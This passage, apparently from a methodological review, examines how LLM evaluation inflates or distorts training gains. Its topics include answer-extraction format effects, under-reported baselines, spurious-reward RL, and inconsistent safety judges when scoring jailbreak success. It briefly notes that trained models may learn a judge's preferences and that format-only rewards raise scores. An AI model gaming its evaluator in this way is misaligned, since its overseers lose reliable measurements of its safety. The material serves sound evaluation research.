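Keeping only clearly positive gains raises the share somewhat. Including every readable comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers it to 75 percent. The 46 comparisons also overlap heavily. They come from four pairs built on three base models, all with 7 billion parameters. The Qwen pairs account for 98.5 percent of the total gain, and two extractors that search only for the last box account for 89 percent of it. The confidence interval reflects uncertainty from the choice of questions but not from the choice of models.

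The cause is that the base models boxed their answers less often. Where the fixed extractor found an answer, 26.6 percent of the base models' responses contained a box, compared with 58.3 percent of the trained models'. Truncation does not explain this, because the difference was even larger on questions where neither model reached the token limit. On ordinary mathematics problems, both kinds of model boxed nearly every answer, and the box-only extractors showed almost no format gain. Asking for a box in the template only partly helped the base models, and the share was still 79 percent.

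### How far the format share can be trusted

The table shows the gain from training as measured with each of five extractors. The first pair of models answered 500 ARC-Challenge questions, and the second, from a small pilot, answered 100 questions from ARC-Challenge and MMLU.

| Extractor | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (last box only) | 30.6 | 0.0 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero (last box, otherwise the whole response) | 30.6 | 5.0 |
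| Qwen2.5-Math (box, then letters in the text) | 1.0 | −16.0 |
| simple-evals (a line with "Answer:") | −1.8 | −19.0 |
| Fixed extractor | 9.8 | −19.0 |

Both columns contain a reversal, even though only the program that reads the responses varies within each column. Across all pairs, benchmarks and templates, the highest and lowest gains from the public extractors differed by a median of 15 points.

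The fixed extractor makes mistakes too. On the Qwen pair, it missed the answer in 56 of the base model's 500 responses but only 7 of the trained model's, so even a gain of 9.8 points is probably too high. When language models read the responses to 80 of these questions, they judged each model right 90 percent of the time. A sample of 80 could miss a gain of a few points, but this one showed no sign of a gain as large as 9.8. In the Llama pilot, training had moved the answers to places the fixed extractor doesn't search. Where it did find an answer, the trained model was right 75.5 percent of the time and the base model 73.8 percent, so the apparent loss of 19 points does not reflect a loss of knowledge.

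Lyu checked the main result with language models that shared no code with the fixed extractor. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 each read 2,720 responses without the answer key or the name of the model that wrote each one, and a third model settled their disagreements. Their readings gave a format share of 77 percent, with an interval from 69.6 to 84.9. They found some answers that the fixed extractor had missed, and these were correct more often in the trained models' responses. The sample was too small to distinguish 77 from 82 percent, and no person has checked the responses.

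The result did not hold for a larger pair. For Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with a different recipe, DAPO, the format share was 2.1 percent over nine comparisons, with an interval from −18.5 to 19.9. This base model already boxed 99.2 percent of its answers when the template asked for a box. Without that request, the trained model used a box in 14.8 percent of its responses. Lyu had declared in advance that a share below 40 percent on this pair would restrict the finding to models with 7 billion parameters or fewer. Size may not be the reason, since the pair also differs in its training recipe and its developer.

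The 82 percent is also not an estimate of how much developers have overstated their published gains, because Lyu generated new responses with new templates and applied the box-only extractors to benchmarks that their own repositories do not use them for. For one of the four pairs, the developers reported that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score from 38.0 to 56.6 percent, a gain of 18.6 points. In Lyu's responses from the same pair, with the template that asks for a box, the change is 31.8 points with a box-only extractor, 3.8 with the fixed extractor and −12.2 with Qwen2.5-Math's extractor. None of these measurements reproduces both published scores, so the format gain in the published result remains unknown.

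### Published models on a common harness

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, re-tested published reasoning models on one standard harness. The original papers used temperatures from 0 to 1, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768 and from 1 to 64 runs. The table gives scores for four 1.5-billion-parameter models on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems.

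| Trained model | Published score | Re-tested score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 43.1 | 37.0 | −6.1 |
| OpenRS3 | 46.7 | 29.7 | −17.0 |
| II-Thought | 34.2 | 32.0 | −2.2 |
| FastCuRL | 43.1 | 36.3 | −6.8 |

Hochlehnert and colleagues also re-tested the model that all four started from, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, to find out whether the gains had shrunk too. This model had already learned from a larger model's written reasoning. The improvements from further training fell entirely within the range of scores that the starting model produced when the random seed and sampling settings changed.

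Much of that range is noise. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, and single runs of the same model varied with a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points across the small benchmarks. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least 30 runs. In an earlier version of the paper, they also ran the same models on five computer clusters, and one model's AIME score differed by up to 8 points between clusters.

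Whether a gain survived depended on the kind of training:

- **Reinforcement learning on distilled models** gave little or no statistically significant gain.
- **Reinforcement learning on base models** such as Qwen2.5-Math gave larger gains. But the trained models often scored below the versions that had received ordinary instruction training, with Open-Reasoner-Zero a consistent exception.
- **Supervised fine-tuning** gave gains that held up across benchmarks.

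The models trained with reinforcement learning also did much worse on AIME 2025, a newer set of problems, which suggests that their developers had tuned the methods to the older tests.

The lack of a significant gain on AIME is limited evidence that there was none, because a real gain of a few points could go undetected with only 30 problems. Averaging many runs removes the noise from sampling responses, but at an accuracy of 30 percent, the choice of problems alone can still give a single score a standard error of about 8 points. Comparing the two models problem by problem would reduce this error, but may not reduce it enough to detect such a small gain.

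### Under-reported baselines

A gain can also look too large because researchers tested the base model badly. In a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning. They compared each paper's base-model scores with the official scores from the model's developers, or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues, a team that also included Prabhu. Most of the papers reported base-model scores that were much too low. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than the base model did in a proper evaluation. Chandak and colleagues suspected that the causes were unsuitable temperatures, token limits and answer formats, poor answer extraction, and a lack of worked examples.

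For instance, *Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, Baobao Algorithm Notes' summary of the essay, describes a paper that trained a model to be more confident in its answers. The base model often failed to follow the answer format the paper used for GSM8K. When the base model could put its answers in a box, it outscored the trained model.

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a gain of 21.4 points on MATH-500 after training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. According to Graphcore's summary of the paper, which has the same title, the base model scored 49.4 percent in the paper's own evaluation and 64.3 percent in the standardised one. The trained model scored 70.8 percent, so subtracting 64.3 instead of 49.4 would reduce the gain to 6.5 points.

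But that subtraction compares scores from two different harnesses, and the better harness might have raised the trained model's score just as much. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers without re-running the trained models, so they could show that the gains were uncertain but not that they were wrong.

Two weeks after the essay, Shao and colleagues, who ran the random-reward experiment, published tests that help settle the matter for their own paper. They gave the base model the same MATH-500 problems with five different prompts.

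| Prompt | Accuracy | Responses with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
| SimpleRL-Zoo's | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues' | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% |

They then trained a model with each prompt and tested it with the same prompt. The models trained with the first three prompts reached similar final scores, even though their starting scores differed by almost 14 points. A better prompt therefore helps mainly before training. With the default prompt and correct rewards, training raised the score by 29.1 points to 78.5. If the final score is about the same with SimpleRL-Zoo's prompt, the gain there is only about 15 points.

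In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a post that accompanied these tests, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledged that papers may report different baselines because they use different prompts, and described its own results as robust across several prompts. The direction of a gain can hold across prompts, but its size depends heavily on the prompt.

### Rewarding format alone

The same experiments show that a model can score higher after training even when the reward does not depend on whether its answers are right. Shao and colleagues kept the training data and algorithm the same and changed only the reward.

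| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The base model's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any non-empty box | 13.8 |

The simplest explanation for the last row is that the model learned to write answers that the extractor could find. With the default prompt, only 78.9 percent of the base model's responses had a readable answer. If the unreadable ones were right as often as the readable ones, making them all readable would raise the score from 49.4 to 62.6, which would account for 13.2 points of the 13.8-point gain.

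Shao and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because the "Math Problem:" prompt produced fewer readable answers than the default prompt but higher accuracy. They point instead to the model's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning, which it did in 65 percent of its responses even though nothing ran the code. The model was right in 60.9 percent of responses with code and 35.0 percent of those without. Training that rewarded any boxed answer raised the share of responses with code to about 90 percent. Reinforcement learning makes everything in a rewarded response more likely, including habits that the reward doesn't depend on.

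Two further experiments support this account. Making the untrained model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score to 64.4 percent, slightly more than training with the format reward achieved. When Shao and colleagues gave the format reward only to boxed answers in responses without Python, it stopped improving the model. This second result is not decisive, because discouraging the useful habit of writing Python would itself lower the score and could hide a benefit from more readable answers. Training with correct answers still improved the model when responses with Python earned no reward, so it did more than encourage code.

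The reason random rewards work is less clear. Shao and colleagues attribute the effect to clipping, the part of the training algorithm that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the current probability, so it restrains rare tokens more than common ones and favours the model's existing habits. In this model, those habits included writing useful code. Llama and OLMo models lacked such a habit and mostly gained nothing from random rewards.

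There are two alternatives to the explanation in *Spurious Rewards*, and *Checking the Checkers* (2026) considers the question open. One is that the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could fill in the rest for 54.6 percent of them, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1 8B. The other is that strong models improve with almost any reward. If so, *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) points out, random rewards should also work on new questions. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the model, the four substitute rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points, and rewarding correct answers worked clearly better.

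### Adapting both models to the task

A base model may also do badly because it hasn't been trained on the kind of task in the test. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) gave every model brief reinforcement learning before testing it, including models that had already been trained this way. Each model trained first on one question with a known answer, then on the benchmark's own questions without the answers. In the second stage, it earned a reward for agreeing with the most common of its 32 responses.

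In the original papers, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27.07 points more than the base model. After the extra training, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned versions. DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead, which fits Hochlehnert and colleagues' finding that gains from supervised fine-tuning last. The table shows the same pattern for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

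| | MATH-500, published | MATH-500, after practice | OlympiadBench, published | OlympiadBench, after practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.6 | 40.5 | 0.1 | 9.6 |
| Trained model | 50.0 | 46.3 | 14.7 | 12.5 |
| Gain | 49.4 | 5.8 | 14.6 | 2.9 |

A model whose score rises from 0.6 to 40.5 percent after a little practice did not lack mathematical ability beforehand. However, the trained model's scores fell, which practice should not cause. The published scores come from another paper's harness, which may account for part of the change in the gain. Memorising the questions is unlikely to explain the improvement, because Wang and Heckel found that models that practised on half of MATH-500 scored almost the same on both halves.

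Wang and Heckel conclude that many published gains come from task familiarity, not better reasoning. Their result counts against a claim that training taught a model to reason in new ways, because the base model does nearly as well after practice with one known answer. But that practice is also reinforcement learning. In *Spurious Rewards*, rewarding the most common answer produced 27.1 of the 29.1 points available on the same base model. A base model that has had this practice is a second trained model, so even if it does as well as the first, that doesn't show the first learned nothing.

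Other evidence suggests that the practice does more than familiarise a model with the format. Practice with majority voting improved the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model's MATH-500 score more than the single worked question did. The benchmarks may also be too easy to show differences between the adapted models. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues found that training on a benchmark's training questions gave nearly the same score as training on its test questions.

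Lyu's method avoids this problem because the models and their responses stay the same, but it can only recover answers that the base model wrote. In a pilot with a different system prompt, the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model gave no readable answer in 45 percent of its responses to MMLU, compared with 24 percent for the trained model. When they did answer, they were about equally accurate. The format share was only 31 percent, because learning to give an answer at all counts as a gain in answers. Wang and Heckel would probably count the same improvement as familiarity.

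The ordinary gain is relevant to people who use a model as released, because they benefit from this improvement. For a researcher testing whether an expensive training method beats a cheap one, the relevant gain is the one that remains after both models have had practice training.

### What carries over to safety training

None of these studies measured a safety gain, but safety training can also produce a format gain, for instance when a keyword check credits a model for using more refusal phrases. An evaluator can test for this as Lyu did, by re-scoring both models' stored responses with a different rule. Safety baselines can be too low as well, for example if developers test the base model without the system prompt it would have in use.

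Safety tests have no close equivalent to the fixed extractor. A response to a multiple-choice question usually contains an answer letter, and Lyu's first two readers agreed on 98.2 percent of the responses. But whether a reply to a dangerous request gives real help is often a matter of judgement, so a second scoring rule may be no more reliable than the first.

Adapting both models before the test would also defeat the purpose of most safety evaluations, which should measure what a model does without special preparation rather than what it can do after practice. A base model that would refuse dangerous requests after a short course of reinforcement learning is still unsafe to release without that training.

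## Experiments on judges and scoring rules in safety benchmarks

Most safety tests have no answer key, so evaluators have to decide whether "unsafe" means that the model failed to refuse, that it discussed something unethical, or that it gave instructions someone could follow. The scoring rule applies that decision, so it partly defines what the test measures.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the success criterion, a precise statement of which behaviour is undesirable, from the judge, an imperfect means of applying it. Either can be at fault. If an evaluator defined an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus", a program could apply that definition perfectly, but the score would not measure safety. Evaluators seldom write down their criterion, and without a written criterion nobody can say how accurate a judge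 is.

### Keyword matching and rubrics

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three rules for scoring jailbreaks, which try to make a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. The keyword rule, which takes the least compute, counts a success if a response contains none of the listed refusal phrases. The other two rules use a trained classifier and a judge that follows a written rubric. The study applied eight jailbreak methods to three small open models, with 50 harmful requests per model, so each method had 150 chances to succeed. The table gives success rates for three of the eight methods.

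| Method | Keyword matching | Classifier | Rubric judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| B | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| C | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |

Method A was the most successful of the eight methods under the keyword rule and the least successful under the rubric judge. Nguyen and colleagues read its 50 final responses from one of the models and found that 31 only restated the request, without refusing or helping. The classifier gave method A a far higher success rate than the rubric judge did and method B a far lower one, so it was not simply stricter. The gap between the keyword rule and the classifier may also come partly from how responses were selected. When a method produced several responses to a request, the keyword rule counted a success if any of them passed, while the classifier scored only one, which a separate program had picked.

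The rubric comes from StrongREJECT, a safety benchmark. The judge decides whether the response is a refusal (*r* = 1 if it is, 0 if not) and rates how specific (*s*) and how convincing (*c*) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

*z = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2)/8*

A refusal always gets 0, and the most specific and convincing answer gets 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted anything above 0.5 as a success. A response rated 3 on both scales gets 0.5 and counts as safe, while one more point on either scale raises it to 0.625, which counts as harmful. Small changes to the formula can change how responses near the threshold are classified. If an evaluator divided *s* + *c* by 10 instead, the response with two 3s would get 0.6 and count as harmful.

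The rubric also contains decisions about what counts as harm. The judge must choose the higher rating when in doubt, ignore most disclaimers, and treat a response without specific, useful information as a refusal. Another careful author might have made all of these decisions differently.

Keyword rules can also miss harmful responses. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a phrase-matching detector labelled less than 1 percent of responses unsafe and missed most of the unsafe ones. A language-model judge did much better. On 185 responses that a person had also labelled, its agreement with that person on unsafe compliance was 0.86 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

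The evidence favours structured rubrics over both keywords and a single overall verdict. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (2024) introduced the StrongREJECT rubric and found that it came closer to human ratings than earlier automated evaluators. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) ran six evaluation methods on the same judge model and found that their agreement with human labels still differed substantially. The two best methods, one of which was StrongREJECT, split the judgement into parts. But accuracy with one judge model does not guarantee accuracy with another. Nguyen and colleagues used the rubric with a different model and did not validate it, so 2.7 percent may not be method A's true success rate, though it is far more believable than 96 percent.

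How researchers treat refusals has also reversed findings in safety research on scaffolds, the programs that developers build around a model to split up its tasks or review its answers.

### Rewording the judge's instructions

A judge's marks depend on how the evaluator words the instructions, even when the definition of harm is fixed. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 prompts for one judge model, Claude Sonnet 4-6, all defining harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behaviour in question. Half of the prompts told the judge to break each response into separate claims, and the other half asked for an overall assessment. Half of each group also gave it the role of an expert. Zhang wrote three versions of each of the four combinations. The judge applied every prompt to the same set of responses from six models to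 the 400 requests in HarmBench, a widely used safety benchmark.

| Model tested | Lowest harmful-response rate | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 13.3% | 37.5% |
| GLM-5 | 7.9% | 26.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4-6 | 4.8% | 21.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 3.9% | 17.7% |
| MiniMax M2 | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.2% | 5.2% |

Most of the variation came from differences in wording that should be equivalent in a multiverse analysis. Among prompts with the same structure and the same kind of role, DeepSeek's rate varied by up to 20.1 points. The third version of each prompt was consistently among the harshest. In the prompts with an expert role, the judge was a "seasoned content safety specialist" in the third version and a "senior AI safety evaluator" in the first.

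The wording also affected some models' scores more than others', which is what matters for a training gain. Suppose DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 were the same model before and after safety training. The reduction in harmful responses would be 10.1 points with one judge prompt and 32.3 with another. All 12 prompts would show a reduction, but a developer could triple the reported improvement by rewording the judge's instructions.

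The models' ranking changed less than their scores. Kendall's tau, a measure of rank agreement that is 1 for identical orders, averaged 0.89 between pairs of prompts. DeepSeek V3 ranked least safe under every prompt, and the models that changed places had similar scores. When Zhang repeatedly resampled the 400 requests, GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4-6 changed places between at least two prompts in 83.6 percent of the samples. One unusual prompt out of 12 is enough to meet this standard, so it is easy to meet.

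The results by category suggest that much of the problem is confined to copyright. The harmful-response rate moved by 39.6 points for copyright, by 1.6 to 5.4 points for five other categories, and not at all for harassment. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, so they account for about 10 of the roughly 12 points by which the average rate across the six models moved. Zhang suggests that people could reasonably disagree about whether, for example, paraphrasing a protected text is harmful. The shared definition may also fit copyright poorly, because a copied passage is not really "actionable information". An evaluator could therefore remove much of the sensitivity by writing a separate rule for copyright.

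Zhang also tried three judge models, but gave them different prompts. The average harmful rate was 14.2 percent with GLM-5 as judge and 7.9 percent with Claude Sonnet 4-6, but the prompt wording may explain the entire difference. GLM-5 received only the harsh third versions of the prompts, and with those versions Claude Sonnet 4-6 averaged about 17 percent in the main experiment.

The study has no human labels, so it cannot show which prompt was most accurate. The judge may have been too strict when the rate was 37.5 percent, and it may have missed harmful responses when the rate was 13.3 percent. Claude Sonnet 4-6 also graded its own responses, and models used as judges sometimes favour their own responses.

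A judge's marks can also change with the numerical scale. *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) varied only the range of marks, keeping the responses, criteria and judge the same. On Arena-Hard, a test of general response quality, the average mark was equivalent to 97.4 out of 100 on a scale from 0 to 5, 93.3 on a scale from 0 to 10, and 88.3 on a scale from 0.3 to 0.7, though few evaluators would choose the last scale. Changing the scale moved 19.9 percent of marks by more than 10 points on tasks that require judgement, and 11.8 percent on tasks with checkable answers. The study did not test safety judges, but grading harm also requires judgement, and a safety score with a cut-off can change when marks shift slightly.

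### Crossing prompt sets with scorers

Two benchmarks usually differ in both their prompts and their scoring, so comparing their published scores cannot separate the two effects. Khan and Hadfield-Menell applied the scorer from each of five benchmarks to the prompts from all five, which gave 25 combinations for each of 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that response. The table shows how many responses to the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, each scorer marked as unsafe.

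| Scorer | Responses marked unsafe |
|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | 45% |
| HarmEval | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | 29% |
| JailbreakBench | 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer treats almost anything that resembles an answer as unsafe, while JailbreakBench's requires specific harmful details.

Across the whole study, changing the scorer moved the results more than changing the prompts. The median standard deviation of a model's unsafe rate was 15.5 percentage points when only the scorer changed and 9.9 points when only the prompt set changed. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call this comparison suggestive. The scorer had the larger effect for eight of the 13 models, and the p-value was 0.05. The study also changed each scorer as a whole, so it cannot separate the effects of the judge model, the rubric and the threshold.

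How much the scorer matters can also depend on the prompts. Scorers disagreed most about responses to HarmEval's prompts, which its creators had selected partly for toxic language, and least about responses to prompts that asked for something specific. Some supposedly harmful requests are not harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues checked ten requests that another study had listed as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They judged that answering would clearly violate the policy for only one request, and that seven were borderline and two were clearly acceptable.

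Khan and Hadfield-Menell then ranked the models under each combination, leaving out the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely distinguished between them. Gemma-2 was always among the three safest, and two "abliterated" models, modified to remove their tendency to refuse, were always among the four least safe. The three models whose ranks varied most had all been fine-tuned for a specialist field. One finance model's ranks spanned nine places out of 13, and the other two models' ranks spanned six.

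Changes in a fine-tuned model's rank matter for training gains because they are a sign that the choice of scorer affects some models more than others. If a different scorer changes the fine-tuned model's score but not that of the model it came from, the measured effect of fine-tuning on safety can grow, shrink or change sign. However, the study did not compare the fine-tuned models with their starting points, and middle-ranked models may be so close together that a few points move one of them several places. The results are a good reason to test a safety gain with more than one scorer, but they do not measure how much such gains vary.

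The disagreement also depended on the type of harm. For fraud, different benchmarks ranked the models similarly, with an average correlation of 0.84. The correlation was 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the responses to the most disputed prompts and found that many were borderline, such as a refusal followed by an explanation of the topic, which some scorers penalise and others accept.

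### Counting repeated attempts

A safety score also depends on how many chances a model has to fail. If each response to a request has a probability *p* of being harmful, and the attempts are independent, then

*probability of at least one harmful response in K attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^K*

If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p* = 0.01, the probability of at least one success is 1 percent for one attempt and about 60 percent for 90. The second figure sounds far worse, even though the model and the request are the same.

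The number of attempts can change a safety gain just as much. Suppose training reduces *p* from 0.05 to 0.01 on every request.

| Attempts per request | Before training | After training | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 1.0% | 4.0 points |
| 90 | 99.0% | 59.5% | 39.5 points |
| 400 | 100.0% | 98.2% | 1.8 points |

All three reductions are correct, but they measure different things. The first applies to an ordinary user who asks once, and the other two apply to people who keep trying. An evaluator should therefore not average them or compare one model's score from the first row with another's from the second.

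Published comparisons sometimes make the mistake of giving one jailbreak method more attempts than another. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a study that reported a success rate of 89 percent for its own method and 31 percent for a rival. The study's method had 392 responses per request to choose from, while the rival had one.

The formula also assumes that every request has the same *p*. If a model always complied with 1 percent of requests and never with the rest, its single-attempt rate would also be 1 percent, but the rate would still be 1 percent after 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues saw the effect of such differences when they collected 49 responses per request at each of many sampling settings. About 20 percent of individual responses were harmful except at the highest temperatures. But the share of requests with at least one harmful response rose with the temperature,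 because more requests had a small chance of producing one instead of practically none. An evaluator therefore can't calculate the result of 90 attempts from the average single-attempt rate.

Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to make mistakes. If a judge wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless responses, and these errors are independent, it will flag at least one of 50 harmless responses about 39.5 percent of the time. Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 each of 50 unaltered harmful requests 100 times. The keyword rule found at least one success for every request, the rubric judge found at least one for 50 percent of requests, and a rough manual reading found at least one for 42 percent. With one attempt per request, all three scoring procedures had given this model a success rate of zero. The manual reading had no formal criteria, but it suggests that repeated attempts revealed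 real unsafe behaviour as well as scoring errors.

### Noisy judges, biased judges and different definitions

A judge can be noisy, giving the same response different marks on different occasions, or biased, making errors that favour certain kinds of response. Two judges can also disagree without either making a mistake, because they apply different definitions of harm. Each problem affects a training gain differently and needs a different remedy.

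Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, measured noise by asking two small OpenAI models the same 29 questions 50 times, each about which of two responses was better. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's own majority verdict. Most questions were much more stable, but the rate exceeded 20 percent for 28 percent of questions. A majority vote required 11 repetitions, on average, to have a 95 percent chance of matching the 50-run result. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the noise but did not eliminate it. Yagubyan did not study safety and deliberately chose responses of similar quality, so a judge would probably be steadier when marking a plain refusal.

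A small safety gain can change sign between runs. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested a reasoning model before and after reinforcement learning meant to make it safer. In one run, the trained model's unsafe rate was 3.0 points higher than the original's. In another run with the same recorded settings, it was 5.5 points lower. The researchers then collected eight responses to each of 200 requests and found a difference of −0.2 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −1.9 to 1.6. The noise came from both the judge and the rest of the evaluation, and averaging more responses reduced it.

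Averaging does not remove bias. Let α be the true share of harmful responses. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected score as

*expected score = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)*

where TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of harmful responses that the judge flags, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless ones that it flags by mistake. If both rates are the same before and after training, subtracting the two scores gives

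*measured change = (TPR − FPR) × true change*

A judge with a true positive rate of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 10 percent would measure a true reduction of 20 points as 16 points. Errors that affect both models equally therefore make a gain look smaller, but they cannot reverse it unless the judge is worse than guessing.

A judge that is equally accurate on two models can still produce a false gain if its errors differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, half of each model's responses are harmful and the judge is right 80 percent of the time on both. It flags 76 percent of the first model's harmful responses and 16 percent of its harmless ones, which gives an expected score of 0.46. For the second model, the rates are 90 and 30 percent, and the expected score is 0.60. If the second model were a trained version of the first, training would appear to have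 made it 14 points less safe.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite an experiment in which judges often mistook one Claude model's way of declining for harmful compliance, but rarely did so with other models. Training that changes how a model declines could also change how often judges make this mistake.

Differences in the definition of safety are clearest in Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. Six judge models assessed responses to requests involving violence and similar harms, and to requests involving automated decisions or advice in regulated fields such as finance. The judges mostly agreed about the safety of responses in the first group. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 differed from the other judges by rating most responses unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice at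 all. To resolve this disagreement, the evaluator has to decide whether giving the advice is acceptable, since rerunning the judge or correcting a bias would not settle it.

High agreement can also be uninformative. Vishnubhotla and colleagues translated the responses into five languages and checked whether each judge's verdicts stayed the same. On the second kind of request, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.7 percent of the time. But the judge had given nearly every response the same label, which made high agreement almost inevitable. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for agreement by chance, was only 0.09 out of a possible 1.

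Judges can disagree on most of the responses they score. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three judges scored about 280,000 responses from models with a safety modification and were unanimous on only 22 percent. If each label had two options, three judges flipping coins would be unanimous 25 percent of the time. Two of the judges were small models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and stronger ones might agree more. The paper based its main results on the majority vote, which produces a verdict even when judges disagree and so can hide how often they do.

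Definitions of unsafe output can also differ in which part of the output they cover. Latif and colleagues switched explicit reasoning on and off in four sizes of Qwen3. Reasoning raised the unsafe rate by 1.7 to 9.1 points when only final answers counted, and by 5.2 to 13.4 points when harmful content in the reasoning counted too. Including the reasoning makes sense for an open model whose users can read it, while judging only the final answer makes sense for a product that hides the reasoning.

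Researchers must also decide how to score missing answers. On one benchmark, the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B gave a final answer to only 63.8 percent of the requests, and 18.3 percent of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7 percent, even though a response that never reaches an answer is not a refusal.

### What human labels can settle

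Human labels can measure a judge's mistakes once evaluators have agreed on a definition. People label a sample of responses from both the original and the trained model, without knowing which is which, and the evaluator calculates TPR and FPR separately for each. Rearranging the earlier formula then gives an estimate of the true rate:

*α = (score − FPR)/(TPR − FPR)*

In the example with scores of 0.46 and 0.60, the correction gives 0.5 for both models, which removes the false difference. It needs enough labels to estimate the error rates well, especially when the true and false positive rates are close together.

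Agreement between judges is no substitute for human labels. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four safety judges with human labels for 6,642 responses to jailbreak attempts. For some kinds of request, the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. Averaging them didn't correct this, because they tended to fail on the same responses.

The study found that judges were barely better than a coin flip, but it tested them on a difficult sample. To save effort, the researchers asked people to label only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the plain refusals, which judges usually get right. The researchers then balanced the sample so that half of it was harmful. Accuracy near 50 percent on this sample does not mean that half of all marks in a safety test are wrong. The sample also leaves out harmful responses that the first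 judge missed, so the labels provide no information about them.

Human labels also depend on a definition of harm. In the same study, a response could count as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if the instructions it gave would not work. StrongREJECT's rubric also considers how convincing and specific the response is. A judge that follows the rubric correctly could therefore disagree with the human labels and appear inaccurate. Which definition is better depends on what the developer claims, so it can't be determined from the labels.

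Some cases remain unclear even with a detailed policy. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a Chinese safety benchmark with the labels safe, unsafe and "disputed". Several models proposed the labels, and three safety experts checked samples of them. When the team tested seven automated judges, none was best at both catching unsafe responses and leaving safe ones unflagged, so the choice of judge depends on which error matters more.

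Independent labels are especially important when a judge has also guided the training, because the model may learn that judge's preferences instead of safer behaviour. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reduced this risk by scoring each trained model with whichever of two judges had not produced its training data. Latif and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 both to provide rewards for their own safety training method and to score the main test, where the unsafe rate fell from 15.4 to 9.9 percent. Part of that improvement could be specific to the judge, and human labels for both models' responses would be the most direct way to check.

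## A preregistered specification curve for safety benchmarks

Most of the experiments on judges changed only how a response was marked. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) also changed how the model produced the response, then analysed the results under hundreds of specifications to find out whether safety scores hold when a model works inside a scaffold. The study compares ways of using finished models, so it does not measure training gains. But it shows how differently six models react to the same change of conditions, and interactions between model and conditions can change a training gain.

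The idea came from a joint exercise in late 2024, according to Gringras's post *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*. Government evaluators from the United States, Britain and Singapore ran GSM8K on the same model and got different results. They traced the difference to answer extraction and token limits.

Gringras revised the paper in October 2026, and several figures now differ from the ones published in February and March, which other papers cite.

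### Six models and three scaffolds

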